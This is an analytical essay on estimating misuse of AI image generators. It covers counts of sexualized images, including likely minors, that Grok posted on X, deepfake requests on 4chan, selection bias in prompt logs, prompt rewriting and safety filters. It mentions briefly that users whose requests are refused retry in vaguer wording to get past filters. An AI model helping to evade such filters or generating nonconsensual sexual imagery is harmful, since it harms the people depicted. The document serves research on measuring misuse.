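A fourth, even higher figure comes from the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who calculated that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualized, as TechSpot reports. Oh watched the account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). If those were 85 percent of the total, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour. The New York Times count averages more than 20,000 an hour, so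 Oh's analysis probably captured only part of the account's output, which may have been more sexual than the rest.

### Scaling up from 101 images of children

The most often repeated figure, 23,000 sexualized images of children, was extrapolated from 101 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center counted 12,995 sexualized images in the sample of 20,000, including 101 that were likely to show children. The Center scaled these counts up to 3,002,712 and 23,338. Both estimates imply a total of about 4.62 million images, so each image in the sample stands for about 231.

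For a rare item in a random sample, the standard deviation of the count is roughly its square root. The 95 percent range for the count is therefore

101 ± 1.96 × √101 ≈ 81 to 121

Multiplying by 231 gives about 19,000 to 28,000 images. The margin of error is about 20 percent of the estimate, compared with 1 percent for the estimate of three million.

This calculation doesn't need the design effect that widens margins of error when a few users send many prompts. The Center drew images at random and made a claim only about the collection it drew them from, so the number of people who requested them doesn't matter. That number would matter for a claim about the share of users who asked for such pictures, or about what users would request next month.

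The range covers only sampling error. People checked every image the model labeled as a sexualized child, which should have removed most false alarms, but this check could not find images the model had missed. The true number could therefore be above the range. The estimate also leaves out cartoons, which the Center estimated separately at about 9,900.

Others have changed the wording when repeating the number. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The Center's figure is a central estimate, and the true number could be 19,000 because of sampling error alone. Child sexual abuse material is also a legal category whose limits vary by country, while the Center's definition includes any realistic picture of a child in swimwear.

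Bouchaud's sample was the same size but yielded 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, less than a third of the Center's count. This difference is also too large to be due to chance. The sample's earlier period may partly explain it, and Bouchaud looked only at clothing, whereas the Center also counted sexual poses. Bouchaud also searched by hand only among the 2 percent of images in which Gemini judged someone to be 18 or younger. That 2 percent includes fully dressed children, so it is not a share of sexualized images.

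The timing of the download also matters. On January 15, 29 percent of the 101 sexualized images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible in posts on X, so someone who started collecting that day might have concluded that such images were far rarer than they had been.

### Who asked

To study requests as well as pictures, Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between December 25 and January 1. A language model judged that at least a quarter of them asked for an image. AI Forensics later described the same posts as "50k requests made by users" on its web page, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), and the policy brief published two weeks after that calls all 50,000 prompts for image generation. By the original count, about 12,500 were confirmed image requests, so a reader who relies on the brief could overstate the number in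 the sample by a factor of four.

The brief states that 83 percent of requesters appeared male. This figure comes from a program that found a face in 30 percent of the requesters' profile pictures and classed 83 percent of those faces as male. First names gave nearly the same result but were available for only 27 percent of users. Bouchaud acknowledges that both methods are crude. Most requesters were probably men, but the gender of the majority who showed neither a face nor a first name is unknown, and men may be more or less likely than women to show one.

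The 20,000 images came from 8,500 users, an average of 2.4 each. The real average was probably higher, since a partial collection misses some of each person's images. In *Asking Grok*, which covers requests of every kind, most users prompted the account only once.

*Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, looked for the heaviest users. It collected requests from one hour on January 7 and found 1,168 to edit images of women and 457 to edit images of men. It classed 98 percent of the requests about women and 66 percent of those about men as sexualized. Many of the other requests about men aimed to ridicule them, including through racial caricature. More than half of all the requests used similar or repeated wording, which suggests that people were copying each other.

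These percentages don't describe image requests in general. CIR searched by keyword because X limits data access, and says that this biased the selection. The New York Times count averages 20,000 images an hour, so CIR's search probably found fewer than one in ten of that hour's requests. CIR also describes the data as requests for "abusive imagery" in the main text of its article, but as requests for imagery in the annex. If the keywords were themselves sexual, a figure of 98 percent would not be surprising.

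CIR reports that prolific accounts made a substantial share of the requests but doesn't say how large. Of the 20 most active accounts, six had joined X in 2025. Sixteen had some location information, and these were spread over at least ten countries. An hour of data is too short to tell whether prolific accounts dominated the whole episode, because an account that sends thirty requests in an hour may belong to a committed abuser or to someone who has just discovered the feature.

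### Whose pictures, and whether they agreed

Bouchaud found that 95.3 percent of mentions of @Grok were replies, and that 97.5 percent of those replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. AI Forensics' brief presents the first figure as evidence about image abuse, but both figures are based on all mentions, including questions about the news.

These figures still set a minimum for the share of image requests made under someone else's post. Together they mean that about 93 percent of all mentions were under someone else's post. If exactly a quarter of mentions were image requests, and the remaining 7 percent of mentions were all image requests, then 18 of every 25 image requests, or 72 percent, would still have been under someone else's post. The real share was probably much higher.

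Public figures appeared in 6 percent of the images, and Bouchaud infers that most of the rest showed ordinary users or minor influencers. This is plausible, although Gemini can recognize only well-known people, and some of the faces may have been invented. Conger and colleagues also found both celebrities and apparently ordinary users among the women whose pictures Grok altered. Making a model of a real person for Civitai took a set of photos, while users on X needed only the one already in the thread.

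None of the three headline percentages measures consent. The Center didn't look at the prompts, so its three million images include edits of real photos as well as pictures of people who don't exist. They may also include pictures adults requested of themselves.

The threads are better evidence of whether people consented than the images are. Some people objected publicly, such as a woman who wrote on January 5 that she had not given permission and wanted the picture deleted. Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted photos of themselves and asked Grok for something harmless, after which other users asked it to sexualize them. The order of the posts leaves little doubt in cases like these, but most threads are less clear. Silence doesn't show consent, since the person may never have seen the reply. The person who posted a photo may also not be the person in it, so even a request to edit one's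 own post can involve someone who never agreed.

A researcher could estimate the scale by tracing a random sample of sexualized images back through their threads, which none of the three studies did. For each image, the researcher would record whether Grok had edited a photo, who had posted the photo, who had asked for the change and whether anyone had objected. This would give a firm minimum for images made against someone's stated wishes, and a larger group in which a stranger made the request and nothing indicates consent.

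### After the restrictions

By January 13 and 14, fewer than 10 percent of the images AI Forensics collected from @Grok showed people in minimal attire, down from about half at the turn of the year. AI Forensics takes this as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards. X didn't announce its block until January 14, so if safeguards caused the drop, X must have applied some of them before the announcement.

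The people making requests also changed. Verified users accounted for 22 percent of the images before X limited the feature to subscribers, and for virtually all of them afterward. Subscribers may always have made fewer requests for images of people in minimal attire, or they may have become more careful once their accounts were linked to a payment. AI Forensics could test the first possibility with its own data by checking how often verified users' images showed minimal attire before January 9.

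Here too, differing definitions could explain part of the fall from half to under a tenth, though the fall is too large for them to explain all of it. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A one-piece counts as swimwear under the Center's definition, but a classifier looking for "minimal attire" might not flag it.

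Reuters reported in February that X's block applied to public posts. Grok also has its own website and app, where Conger and colleagues found that people could still make sexual images in private. AI Forensics analyzed two thousand conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. This content was much more explicit than @Grok's posts on X. In Wired's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X*, Bouchaud describes about 800 archived links to pictures and videos from Grok's image tool, some of which were very graphic.

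This shows that people used the separate service to produce such material, but not what share of private use was sexual. The 800 links are only those that someone had archived since August, and AI Forensics doesn't explain how it selected the two thousand conversations. After January 14, the public posts also became less reliable evidence of what people wanted, because anyone whose request failed on X could try it in the app. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that had found explicit images still on the platform.

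### Requests on 4chan

Another public record of requests comes from 4chan, a forum where most people post anonymously. On one of its boards, people upload a photo of someone and ask other users to make a sexual image or video from it. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 80,366 posts from January 27 to March 8, 2026. GPT-4o-mini identified 16,876 of them, or 21 percent, as requests. In a check of 200 posts, 95 percent of its labels were correct, so the true share could be anywhere from 16 to 26 percent.

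Consent is much easier to judge on the board than on X, because the board exists for getting sexual pictures of other people. The record also includes requests that nobody fulfilled. Cui and colleagues used a program to look for a matching face among the sexual images in the same thread, and found one for 22.6 percent of requests. They think the true rate is higher, since the program can miss an unclear face. It would also miss any image delivered privately.

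About 75 percent of the requests were for people the researchers' classifier did not recognize as celebrities, a category that includes influencers with more than 10,000 followers. The classifier was right on 88 of 100 test images. Even if every mistake had labeled a celebrity as an ordinary person, ordinary people would still be the subject of about 63 percent of requests. For finished images and videos, the figure is 56 percent, and the same error rate could lower it to 44, so it is less certain that ordinary people were the majority.

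Cui and colleagues conclude that this kind of abuse has shifted from celebrities toward people in users' own social circles. They compare their 56 percent with 4.7 percent in earlier research, but note that the best-known site in that research, MrDeepFakes, allowed only celebrities. Because the rules differed, the comparison can't show how much behavior changed over time. Non-celebrities also aren't necessarily people the requester knows, since a photo can come from a stranger's public profile. Some requesters say how they know the person, but the researchers don't count how many.

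The requests also depend on who answers them. Cui and colleagues identified 61 named accounts that had each posted at least five sexual images or videos. Together these accounts produced 21 percent of the 24,105 items in the study, and one produced 780. Requests peaked when that account opened new threads. Six of the ten most productive accounts ran threads with their own rules about whom people could request, and some excluded celebrities. Part of the 75 percent may therefore reflect what a few producers were willing to make.

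The number of people making requests is unknown because 91 percent of posts are anonymous, whereas on X a researcher can at least count accounts.

The two records also differ in volume. The 4chan board had about 590 sexual images and videos a day, while the New York Times estimate for Grok works out to 200,000 a day. The 4chan items are sexually explicit and many of Grok's showed people in bikinis, so the counts are not directly comparable. But images were also easier to get on X, where a user needed only to type a reply, than on 4chan, where a user had to wait for a stranger with the right software to choose their request.

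## Whether community logs represent typical use

People on X and 4chan asked for quite different pictures in the same few months, and none of the X, 4chan, Discord or Civitai collections shows what people ask image models for in general. A category's share of one log can differ from its share of all use, though the two are easily confused. Even with perfect labels, finding that 4 percent of a server's prompts were sexual would imply that 4 percent of all image requests are sexual only if sexual requests were about as likely as other requests to end up in the log.

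### How selection changes a share

Suppose that a share p of all requests is harmful. An ordinary request has some probability s of ending up in the log, and a harmful one is r times as likely to end up there. Of N requests, the log then contains rs × pN harmful ones and s × (1 − p)N others. When the analyst divides the harmful requests by the total, s and N cancel out:

observed share = rp / (rp + 1 − p)

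If 1 percent of requests are harmful and r is 0.2, the harmful share of the log is 0.002 / 0.992, or 0.2 percent. If r is 5, it is 0.05 / 1.04, or 4.8 percent. Two honest analysts could therefore get results that differ by a factor of 24 for the same behavior. To work back from an observed share q to the true share, the analyst needs to know r:

p = q / (q + r(1 − q))

| r | Share in the log if the true share is 1% | True share if the share in the log is 1% |
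|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 0.2% |

Several steps determine r, and their effects multiply. For example, people who want harmful images might be twice as likely as others to join a server but type only half of their harmful requests in public, and moderators might delete 60 percent of those before anyone downloads the log. Then r is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and a true share of 1 percent appears as 0.4 percent. With other numbers the effects could cancel out, but an analyst couldn't tell from the log alone whether they had.

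A larger log doesn't remove the bias, because the formula no longer contains s or N. With two million independent requests and an r of 5, the analyst would report 4.8 percent with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points, when the true share is 1 percent. A random sample of 1,000 requests has a wider margin, about 0.6 points, but its estimates center on the true share.

McCormack and colleagues cite an estimate that people had made over 15 billion AI images by the time of their study. DiffusionDB's 14 million are less than 0.1 percent of that total, but this small share doesn't by itself make the dataset unrepresentative, since a random sample of the same size would be excellent.

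### From the user to the log

Early users of a new tool often differ from later ones. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations and found that early adopters were disproportionately male. Around 80 percent of users in late 2022 and early 2023 had typically masculine first names, but by June 2025, 52 percent had typically feminine ones (De Vynck, *ChatGPT’s most searched*). Users with typically feminine names were still over half in early 2026 (OpenAI, *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026*, 2026). The people in DiffusionDB were using Stable Diffusion before its public release, so they were probably at least as unusual a group.

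Many people also use image models outside public servers. By the time of McCormack and colleagues' study, Adobe had built its Firefly model into Photoshop, and users had made over 2 billion images with Firefly, more than 140 times as many as DiffusionDB contains. Designers who work in Photoshop and people who use Discord in their spare time probably want different things, but outsiders cannot easily get Firefly's prompts.

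Each community also has its own idea of what is worth making. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts*, Han and Iliadis (2024) collected one month's top 500 posts from each of three Reddit communities. Post titles in r/StableDiffusion were mostly about software and technique. In r/midjourney, people showed off pictures and discussed prompts, and in r/weirddalle they competed to produce the most creative or entertaining result. Portraits of women were prominent in r/StableDiffusion, while r/weirddalle had more posters, product photos and images meant to shock.

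A community that rewards funny pictures, such as r/weirddalle, will contain more of them than ordinary use does. Studying that subreddit alone could suggest that people mainly use image models for jokes, but in Google's study of Gemini, absurdity or humor appeared in 2.6 percent of conversations in Argentina, the country where it was most common. Part of this gap comes from the methods, since Han and Iliadis looked at popular r/weirddalle posts with an above-average number of comments, and Google's count probably misses some jokes.

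Being watched can change what people ask for. Content from Grok's separate app was far more explicit than the account's public posts on X, and some of the app's users would presumably never have made the same requests in a public thread. The formula is a simplification because it treats requests as fixed and covers only which ones are logged. Even a complete record of a public channel could be a poor guide to what the same people would type in private.

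Moderation usually lowers r for content that breaks the rules, as it probably did in DiffusionDB. Users also keep much of what they make private. On Civitai, at most about one in fifteen creations generated on the site became public.

### Tools and fashions change

A log that was typical when it was collected may not represent current use. The mean prompt length fell from 150 to 101 (apparently in characters) between the 2022 and 2023 Midjourney collections, probably because users needed fewer stock phrases with newer versions. The 2023 prompts also contain many references to Barbie, the subject of a hit film that summer.

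New features can lead to requests that were rare before. The share of ChatGPT messages involving multimedia rose from 2 percent to over 7 percent after OpenAI released a new image generator in spring 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025).

Researchers can't update the older logs by repeating the collection under the same conditions. DiffusionDB, for example, came from Discord, where Stable Diffusion no longer runs. A newer log from another site would differ in its users as well as its date.

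### Weighting and bounds

Weighting can correct for some kinds of selection. Suppose 98 percent of the prompts in a log are in English, and logos make up 2 percent of the English prompts and 6 percent of the others. Logos then make up 2.08 percent of the log. If the analyst knows from another source that only 40 percent of all prompts are in English, the weighted share is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.4 percent.

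Weighting prompts by group works only if the people in the log resemble the rest of their group. A Brazilian who joined an English-speaking server to test an unreleased model may have little in common with a Brazilian shopkeeper using a phone app. If each prompt in another language has a weight of 30, against about 0.4 for an English one, a few unusual users could dominate the result. Weighting also can't correct for a group that is missing from the log altogether.

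If r is unknown, the analyst can choose a plausible range for it and report the resulting range of shares. By the earlier reconstruction, about 4.5 percent of DiffusionDB's distinct prompts are NSFW. The rules and moderators probably pushed r below 1, but an unreleased model may also have attracted people who wanted to test its limits, which would raise r. If r is between 0.2 and 2, the true share would be between 2.3 and 19 percent. The range for r is a judgment, and readers can substitute their own.

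It is often more useful to ask how extreme r would have to be to overturn a conclusion. If a harmful kind of request makes up 0.1 percent of a log, its true share exceeds 1 percent only if r is below about 0.1. An r that low is quite possible on a strictly moderated server but would be hard to explain in a random sample of a provider's unfiltered log.

An analyst can still calculate limits on the true share without assuming anything about r. If the log covers a fraction c of all requests and the observed share is q, the true share lies between cq, when none of the missing requests have the property, and cq + (1 − c), when all of them do. About 73 percent of the images that people posted on Civitai in April 2024 were NSFW. With coverage of one in fifteen, the NSFW share of everything people made there could be anywhere from 5 to 98 percent. Limits this wide are valid but not much use, so analysts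 usually have to defend some assumption about r.

### Comparing sources on the same questions

The public logs differ most clearly from wider use in language. Wang and colleagues classified 98.3 percent of DiffusionDB's unique prompts as English. The next most common languages were German (5,200 prompts), French (4,600), Italian (3,200) and Spanish (3,000). McCormack and colleagues put English at 99.9 percent of the same collection and 99.1 percent of the 2023 Midjourney prompts.

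The two similar-looking figures for DiffusionDB imply very different numbers of prompts in other languages, roughly 31,000 and 1,300. Both teams seem to have used the same language detector, so the difference probably comes from how they cleaned the prompts and treated doubtful cases. McCormack and colleagues, for example, counted emoji as English.

Google's sample has a very different mix of languages from the three Discord logs. Tucker-Ray and colleagues found many users in the United States, India and Brazil, and they list English, Spanish, Arabic and Portuguese among the more common languages. Portuguese isn't among the five most common languages in any of the Discord logs.

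These figures don't measure quite the same thing. Google used the default language and home country that users report, while the Discord studies classified the text of each prompt. Stable Diffusion was trained mainly on images with English descriptions, so some people who spoke other languages may have typed in English to get better results. The Discord figures therefore don't show that 98 or 99 percent of users were English speakers, but the logs still contain very little evidence of how people phrase requests in Arabic or Portuguese.

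Practical uses are harder to compare because the researchers grouped different things. Google sorted conversations by purpose, mostly into practical categories, and its clusters include floor plans, garden layouts, pictures of shoes and cakes for online shops, and worksheets for schools. McCormack and colleagues grouped style phrases, a method that would reveal few floor plans even if the logs contained thousands. The best-known topics from the Discord logs are art, photography, resolution and lighting, but this difference doesn't show that people moved from art to practical work.

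A fairer comparison would define "floor plan" and "product picture", then count the users who asked for each in DiffusionDB. A low count could still be due to differences between the tools, since Nano Banana can combine several reference pictures and keep a face or object the same across images. Tucker-Ray and colleagues say they can't tell which uses are new and which have only become cheaper.

How often editing requests appear in a log depends largely on the tool. The bot on the Stable Diffusion server made new pictures from typed prompts, so DiffusionDB could hardly contain requests to remove a stranger from a holiday photo, even though people had been asking for such edits on Reddit for years. Gemini users can upload a photo and ask for the change directly. But Google kept only requests made for certain purposes, so its study can't show what share of all image requests are edits.

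Artist names seem to show the sharpest change of all:

| Log | Most mentioned | Dead artists in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDB, 2022 | Greg Rutkowski, James Jean, Lois van Baarle | 1 |
| Midjourney, 2022 | Craig Mullins, Peter Mohrbacher, Tsutomu Nihei | 2 |
| Midjourney, 2023 | Wes Anderson, Frank Frazetta, Gertrude Abercrombie | 5 |
| Gemini, early 2026 | Rembrandt, Salvador Dalí, Francisco Goya | 10 |

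The first three rows are comparable because McCormack and colleagues used a program to find people's names in the prompts, so any artist could appear. Living illustrators and digital artists led both 2022 logs. Rutkowski, a fantasy artist, appeared in 9.6 percent of the DiffusionDB prompts that named anyone. In the 2023 log, Anderson came first with only 0.5 percent. McCormack and colleagues attribute the move toward mainstream art to a larger and more varied group of users.

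The Gemini row can't be added to that trend because Google counted only the 200 most-searched artists, a list that favors well-known names. If Rutkowski wasn't on it, Gemini users could have mentioned him more often than Rembrandt and he still wouldn't appear in the results. Some mentions of Rembrandt may also refer to the style of portrait lighting named after him. Anyone can make a fairer comparison by counting the same 200 names in DiffusionDB.

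### How common image requests are

Company logs have contradicted one popular claim based on public posts. A *Harvard Business Review* article used posts from forums such as Reddit and Quora to rank therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. David Deming, a co-author of the ChatGPT study, points out in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* (Deming, 2025) that relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9 percent of messages. Games and role play, which included treating the chatbot as a girlfriend, added 0.4 percent. People are more likely to write a forum post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that fixed a cover letter. The message count is much better evidence of how often these conversations happened, though it doesn't show how much they mattered to people.

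The same logs show roughly how common image requests are. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia was the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT, and that by the second quarter of 2026 it accounted for 7.8 percent of messages worldwide and more than 10 percent in Brazil and Colombia. The category also includes analyzing and finding media, so requests to create or edit a picture must make up a smaller share.

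OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also has a selection problem. It covers only the plans that individuals usually manage and leaves out company accounts, so OpenAI expects it to underrepresent business use. It also can't include anyone who makes images with Midjourney, Gemini or a model on their own computer.

Surveys can reach people whatever tool they use. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 24 percent of US adults said they ever used chatbots to create or edit images or videos, while 51 percent did not use chatbots at all. So about half of chatbot users (24 out of 49) have used them for images or videos.

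Pew's survey result doesn't conflict with OpenAI's 7.8 percent, because Pew counts people and OpenAI counts messages. Someone who makes one birthday card and sends 500 other messages counts as an image maker in the survey, but only 0.2 percent of their messages are image requests. Pew's question also covers every chatbot, but only one country. A survey is a good way to find out how many people make pictures, but a poor way to measure misuse, because few people would admit to making sexual pictures of their classmates.

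There is less evidence about who makes the images. In the 2025 ChatGPT study, users with typically masculine names were more likely to send multimedia messages. Nearly half of all conversations came from people aged 18 to 25, but that figure covers every kind of use, and people who make images may be younger or older than other users.

### Conclusions that survive the bias

The most important advantage of community logs over company logs is that other people can check them. For example, anyone can download DiffusionDB and read the disputed prompts to find out which of the two teams' conflicting language counts is more accurate. Tucker-Ray and colleagues can't read the conversations behind their results, and neither can their critics.

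The public logs also keep individual prompts, each with a user code. Tucker-Ray and colleagues want to know whether people learn to ask for more as they gain practice, but Google's data doesn't link one conversation to the next. In DiffusionDB, a researcher can follow thousands of people from their first recorded prompt to their last. Those people aren't typical, but how they learn may still be informative, and an experiment could test whether other users learn the same way.

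A single genuine prompt in a public log can also prove that a use exists, whatever r is. The sexual prompts about female celebrities that Wang and colleagues found show that people were already trying to make such pictures in 2022. But a use's absence from the log doesn't prove that it doesn't exist, because r may be close to zero for a request that moderators always delete or that nobody would make in public.

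Some comparisons within a single log survive as well. Dividing the share of requests that have a property by the share that don't gives the odds, and selection multiplies the odds by r:

q / (1 − q) = r × p / (1 − p)

Let r be the chance that a given kind of harmful request appears in the log, divided by the chance that any other request does. If r stays the same from one month to the next, it nearly cancels out when the analyst compares the two months. Suppose the true share of these harmful requests rises from 1 to 3 percent while r stays at 0.2. The share in the log then rises from 0.20 to 0.61 percent. Both levels are far too low, but the roughly threefold increase is still visible.

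The comparison fails if r changes. If moderators become less strict and r rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the share in the log rises from 0.20 to 0.60 percent even though people are asking for the same things. A researcher reporting a trend therefore needs a record of when the rules, the filters and the mix of users changed, and should check whether the rise began before or after those dates.

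## What a prompt does not reveal about purpose, image and effect

Even a log of every request would mostly record text, while claims about use are usually about what people wanted, what pictures they got or what the pictures did. Suppose a woman wants a funny picture of her father as a ship's captain for his retirement party. She types "old ship captain, photorealistic, 8k", gets a stern stranger in uniform, and shows the guests a real photograph instead. The log would contain her prompt and perhaps the image, but it wouldn't show that she wanted a joke about her father or that nobody else saw the result.

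### From wish to text

People who don't get the picture they want often reword the prompt. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023), in *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, studied this rewording in one of Midjourney's channels for newcomers. They collected 693,528 prompts from January 23 to March 1, 2023, and kept the 169,620 that were in English, had a matching image and didn't include an uploaded picture. They divided the prompts into threads, each meant to hold one user's attempts at one picture. Two consecutive prompts went into the same thread if one contained the other, or if more than 30 percent of the distinct words in the pair appeared in both. This rule agreed fairly well with divisions made by hand (F1 score 0.87).

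Most of the 107,051 threads were very short, and the average was 1.58 prompts. In the 645 threads with at least ten prompts, average prompt length grew by two or three words between the first prompt and the tenth.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two explanations for such changes. Users may notice that they left out details and add them, which would make prompts longer and grammatically more complex. They may also pick up wording that works well with Midjourney, which would explain why they repeated words more often and why the share of "magic words", such as "8K" and "beautiful", rose by up to a percentage point. The researchers find some evidence for both but don't estimate how much each contributes.

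Part of the evidence that users converge on a style is weaker than it looks. The researchers split the threads into those whose last prompt was longer than the first and all the others. The threads that got longer had started short, the others had started long, and both groups moved toward similar lengths. But sorting them this way would make the first group start shorter even if lengths varied at random, because a thread that happens to begin with a short prompt will probably end with a longer one. It would be safer to sort threads by their first prompt and look only at changes from the second prompt onward.

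A log also can't show whether what a user wanted stayed the same from one prompt to the next. Someone who adds a laptop to the scene may have wanted it all along or may have just thought of it. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by giving people a fixed goal. Its 1,893 participants each tried at least ten times to reproduce a target picture, with a bonus for the closest copies. The experiment randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a language model that rewrote their prompts without telling them.

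People using DALL-E 3 without the rewriting wrote prompts that were 24 percent longer than those of DALL-E 2 users, although the target pictures were the same. Their images were also closer to the targets. To find out why, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 as well. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction:

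total gain (0.0164) ≈ gain from the better model (0.0084) + gain from prompts written for it (0.0079)

The split is only roughly even. The reported p-value of 0.024 implies that the gain from the prompts could be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.015.

The experiment suggests that clarifying what one wants overlaps with adapting to the model. Nouns and adjectives made up almost the same share of the longer prompts as of the shorter ones, so people were probably adding description rather than filler. They added more of it when the model could use it. On DALL-E 2, the longer prompts gave no clear benefit. Prompt length may therefore change from one log to another because the models differ, even if people still want the same pictures.

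### Words the user never chose

Some services have a language model rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it. In OpenAI's current developer documentation, the example request is for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The rewritten version makes both animals "cute and friendly" and adds a "warm, heartwarming style". It also puts the scarf on the otter, though the original could mean the cat is wearing it. OpenAI returns the rewritten text in a separate field, so a log can keep both versions.

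An analyst who had only the rewritten prompts might wrongly conclude that heartwarming pictures were popular. Counts of repeated prompts would also be wrong. Microsoft tells DALL-E 3 customers that they can't turn off the rewriting and that its results vary, so if one person submitted the same prompt thirty times, the rewritten log could contain thirty different prompts.

Rewriting prompts can also hide attempted misuse. An earlier version of Microsoft's page describes rewriting that steers requests away from public figures, copyrighted characters and harmful content, including sexual and violent images. Counting harmful requests in the rewritten prompts would then miss some attempts. The prompts users typed would include those attempts, but counting them would overstate how many harmful images the model made.

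In an experiment by Jahani and colleagues, having a language model rewrite prompts cut the benefit of DALL-E 3 by 58 percent. They found that the language model often added details or changed the meaning. Such changes matter more to someone copying an exact picture than to someone who just wants a nice picture of a cat, so the loss in ordinary use may be smaller.

### From text to image

Tucker-Ray and colleagues give an example of a request that their text analysis could hardly interpret. A user uploads one picture of their dog and another of a world leader, then types "make this look like this". The text doesn't show which picture should change. A dog posing as a world leader is harmless, but the same five words could accompany a photo of a colleague and a sexual image. A classifier that uses only the text would have to give both requests the same label.

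Even when a prompt describes the whole picture, the model may make something else. The maps of DiffusionDB already suggested this, since the cluster of movie prompts had no counterpart among the images. To find individual failures, Wang and colleagues calculated the cosine distance between the CLIP embeddings of each prompt and its image, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. The mean was 0.7123 and the standard deviation 0.0413. They examined pairs more than four standard deviations above the mean:

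0.7123 + 4 × 0.0413 ≈ 0.878

This gave 13,411 badly matched pairs, or about one for every thousand images in the collection. If the distribution of distances had been exactly normal, only about 440 of 14 million pairs would have been so far from the mean, so most of these failures probably had specific causes.

Many of the mismatches between prompt and image came from unusual settings. One user asked for Superman but got a bowl of soup after choosing a negative value for the setting that controls how closely the image follows the prompt. Others ran the model for only a couple of steps, or asked for very small or very narrow images. About 1,100 mismatched pairs had nearly standard settings, and most of their prompts were very short, not in English or mainly emoji.

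The cutoff is arbitrary and the measure is crude, so one in a thousand isn't the model's overall failure rate. A picture of a woman who looks nothing like the actress named in the prompt would probably still fall well within the cutoff.

### When refused requests disappear

DiffusionDB keeps the images that Stable Diffusion's filter blurred, so researchers can still see what the user asked for. Other datasets lose such requests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed prompts that had no matching image and attributed the missing images to technical problems. Jahani and colleagues removed some prompts that had triggered a safety filter. Both choices make sense in a study of wording, but they would remove much of the evidence from a study of misuse.

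Suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests one year and 2,000 the next, and an improving filter blocks 900 the first year and 1,900 the second. A log of finished images would contain 100 harmful ones each year, so it would show that the number of harmful images stayed level but not that attempts had doubled.

Refused requests can also explain the ones that follow. A user whose explicit prompt is refused may try again in vaguer words, and if the log contains only the successful attempt, that attempt may look innocent. But filters also refuse harmless requests, so not every refusal is a sign of attempted misuse.

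### From image to effect

Most logs record nothing after the image is generated. Midjourney's public channels also show which images users enlarged, and they did so for 25 percent of the prompts in the thread study. But people sometimes enlarge a picture because it is so bad that it's funny, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out, and enlarging it doesn't mean that anyone else saw it. Tucker-Ray and colleagues can't tell whether Gemini users shared their images elsewhere. The Grok threads on X show some of what happened afterward, since some of the people in the photos objected there.

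Incident reports begin with what happened after someone made the image. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study by Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, analyzed 191 cases of misuse reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. In one case, fake images of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly unsettled the stock market. A prompt log might show that someone had asked for such an image, but not that investors reacted to it.

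The most common goal was to influence public opinion (27 percent), followed by making money (21 percent), scams (18 percent) and harassment (6 percent). Marchal and colleagues describe these as shares of cases, but the 249 items in their table are pairings of a tactic with a goal, so a case that involved three tactics could appear three times.

They also counted how often each tactic involved images. The last column below is a guess at what the matching prompts would look like in a log:

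| Tactic | Times linked with images | Likely prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Creating fake online personas | 17 | A portrait of an ordinary person |
| Fabricating events or evidence | 16 | A realistic scene or document |
| Producing or spreading content in bulk | 15 | Almost anything |
| Using a real person's likeness | 12 | A name, or an uploaded photo |
| Sexual images of adults without consent, or of children | 20 | Sexual wording, or an uploaded photo with vague text |
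| Impersonation and copyright infringement | 6 | A named person, work or style |

A newer and larger study, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), examined 499 incidents from two public databases, including 93 that involved systems producing images. Malicious use was the most common cause both overall, contributing to 198 incidents, and among those involving images. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system themselves, such as the subjects of fake pornography, and prompt logs contain very little about these people.

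Incident reports don't always make clear whether harm occurred either. When a report was unclear, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case.

### Why logs and incident reports rank misuse differently

Selection can distort incident databases just as it distorts logs. If users make 10,000 requests for sexual images of private individuals and one in 2,000 leads to a report, the database will contain 5 such incidents. If they make only 100 requests for fake news photos but one in ten leads to a report, it will contain 10. Fake news photos would then be twice as common as the sexual images in the database, even though a complete log would show a hundred times as many requests for the sexual images.

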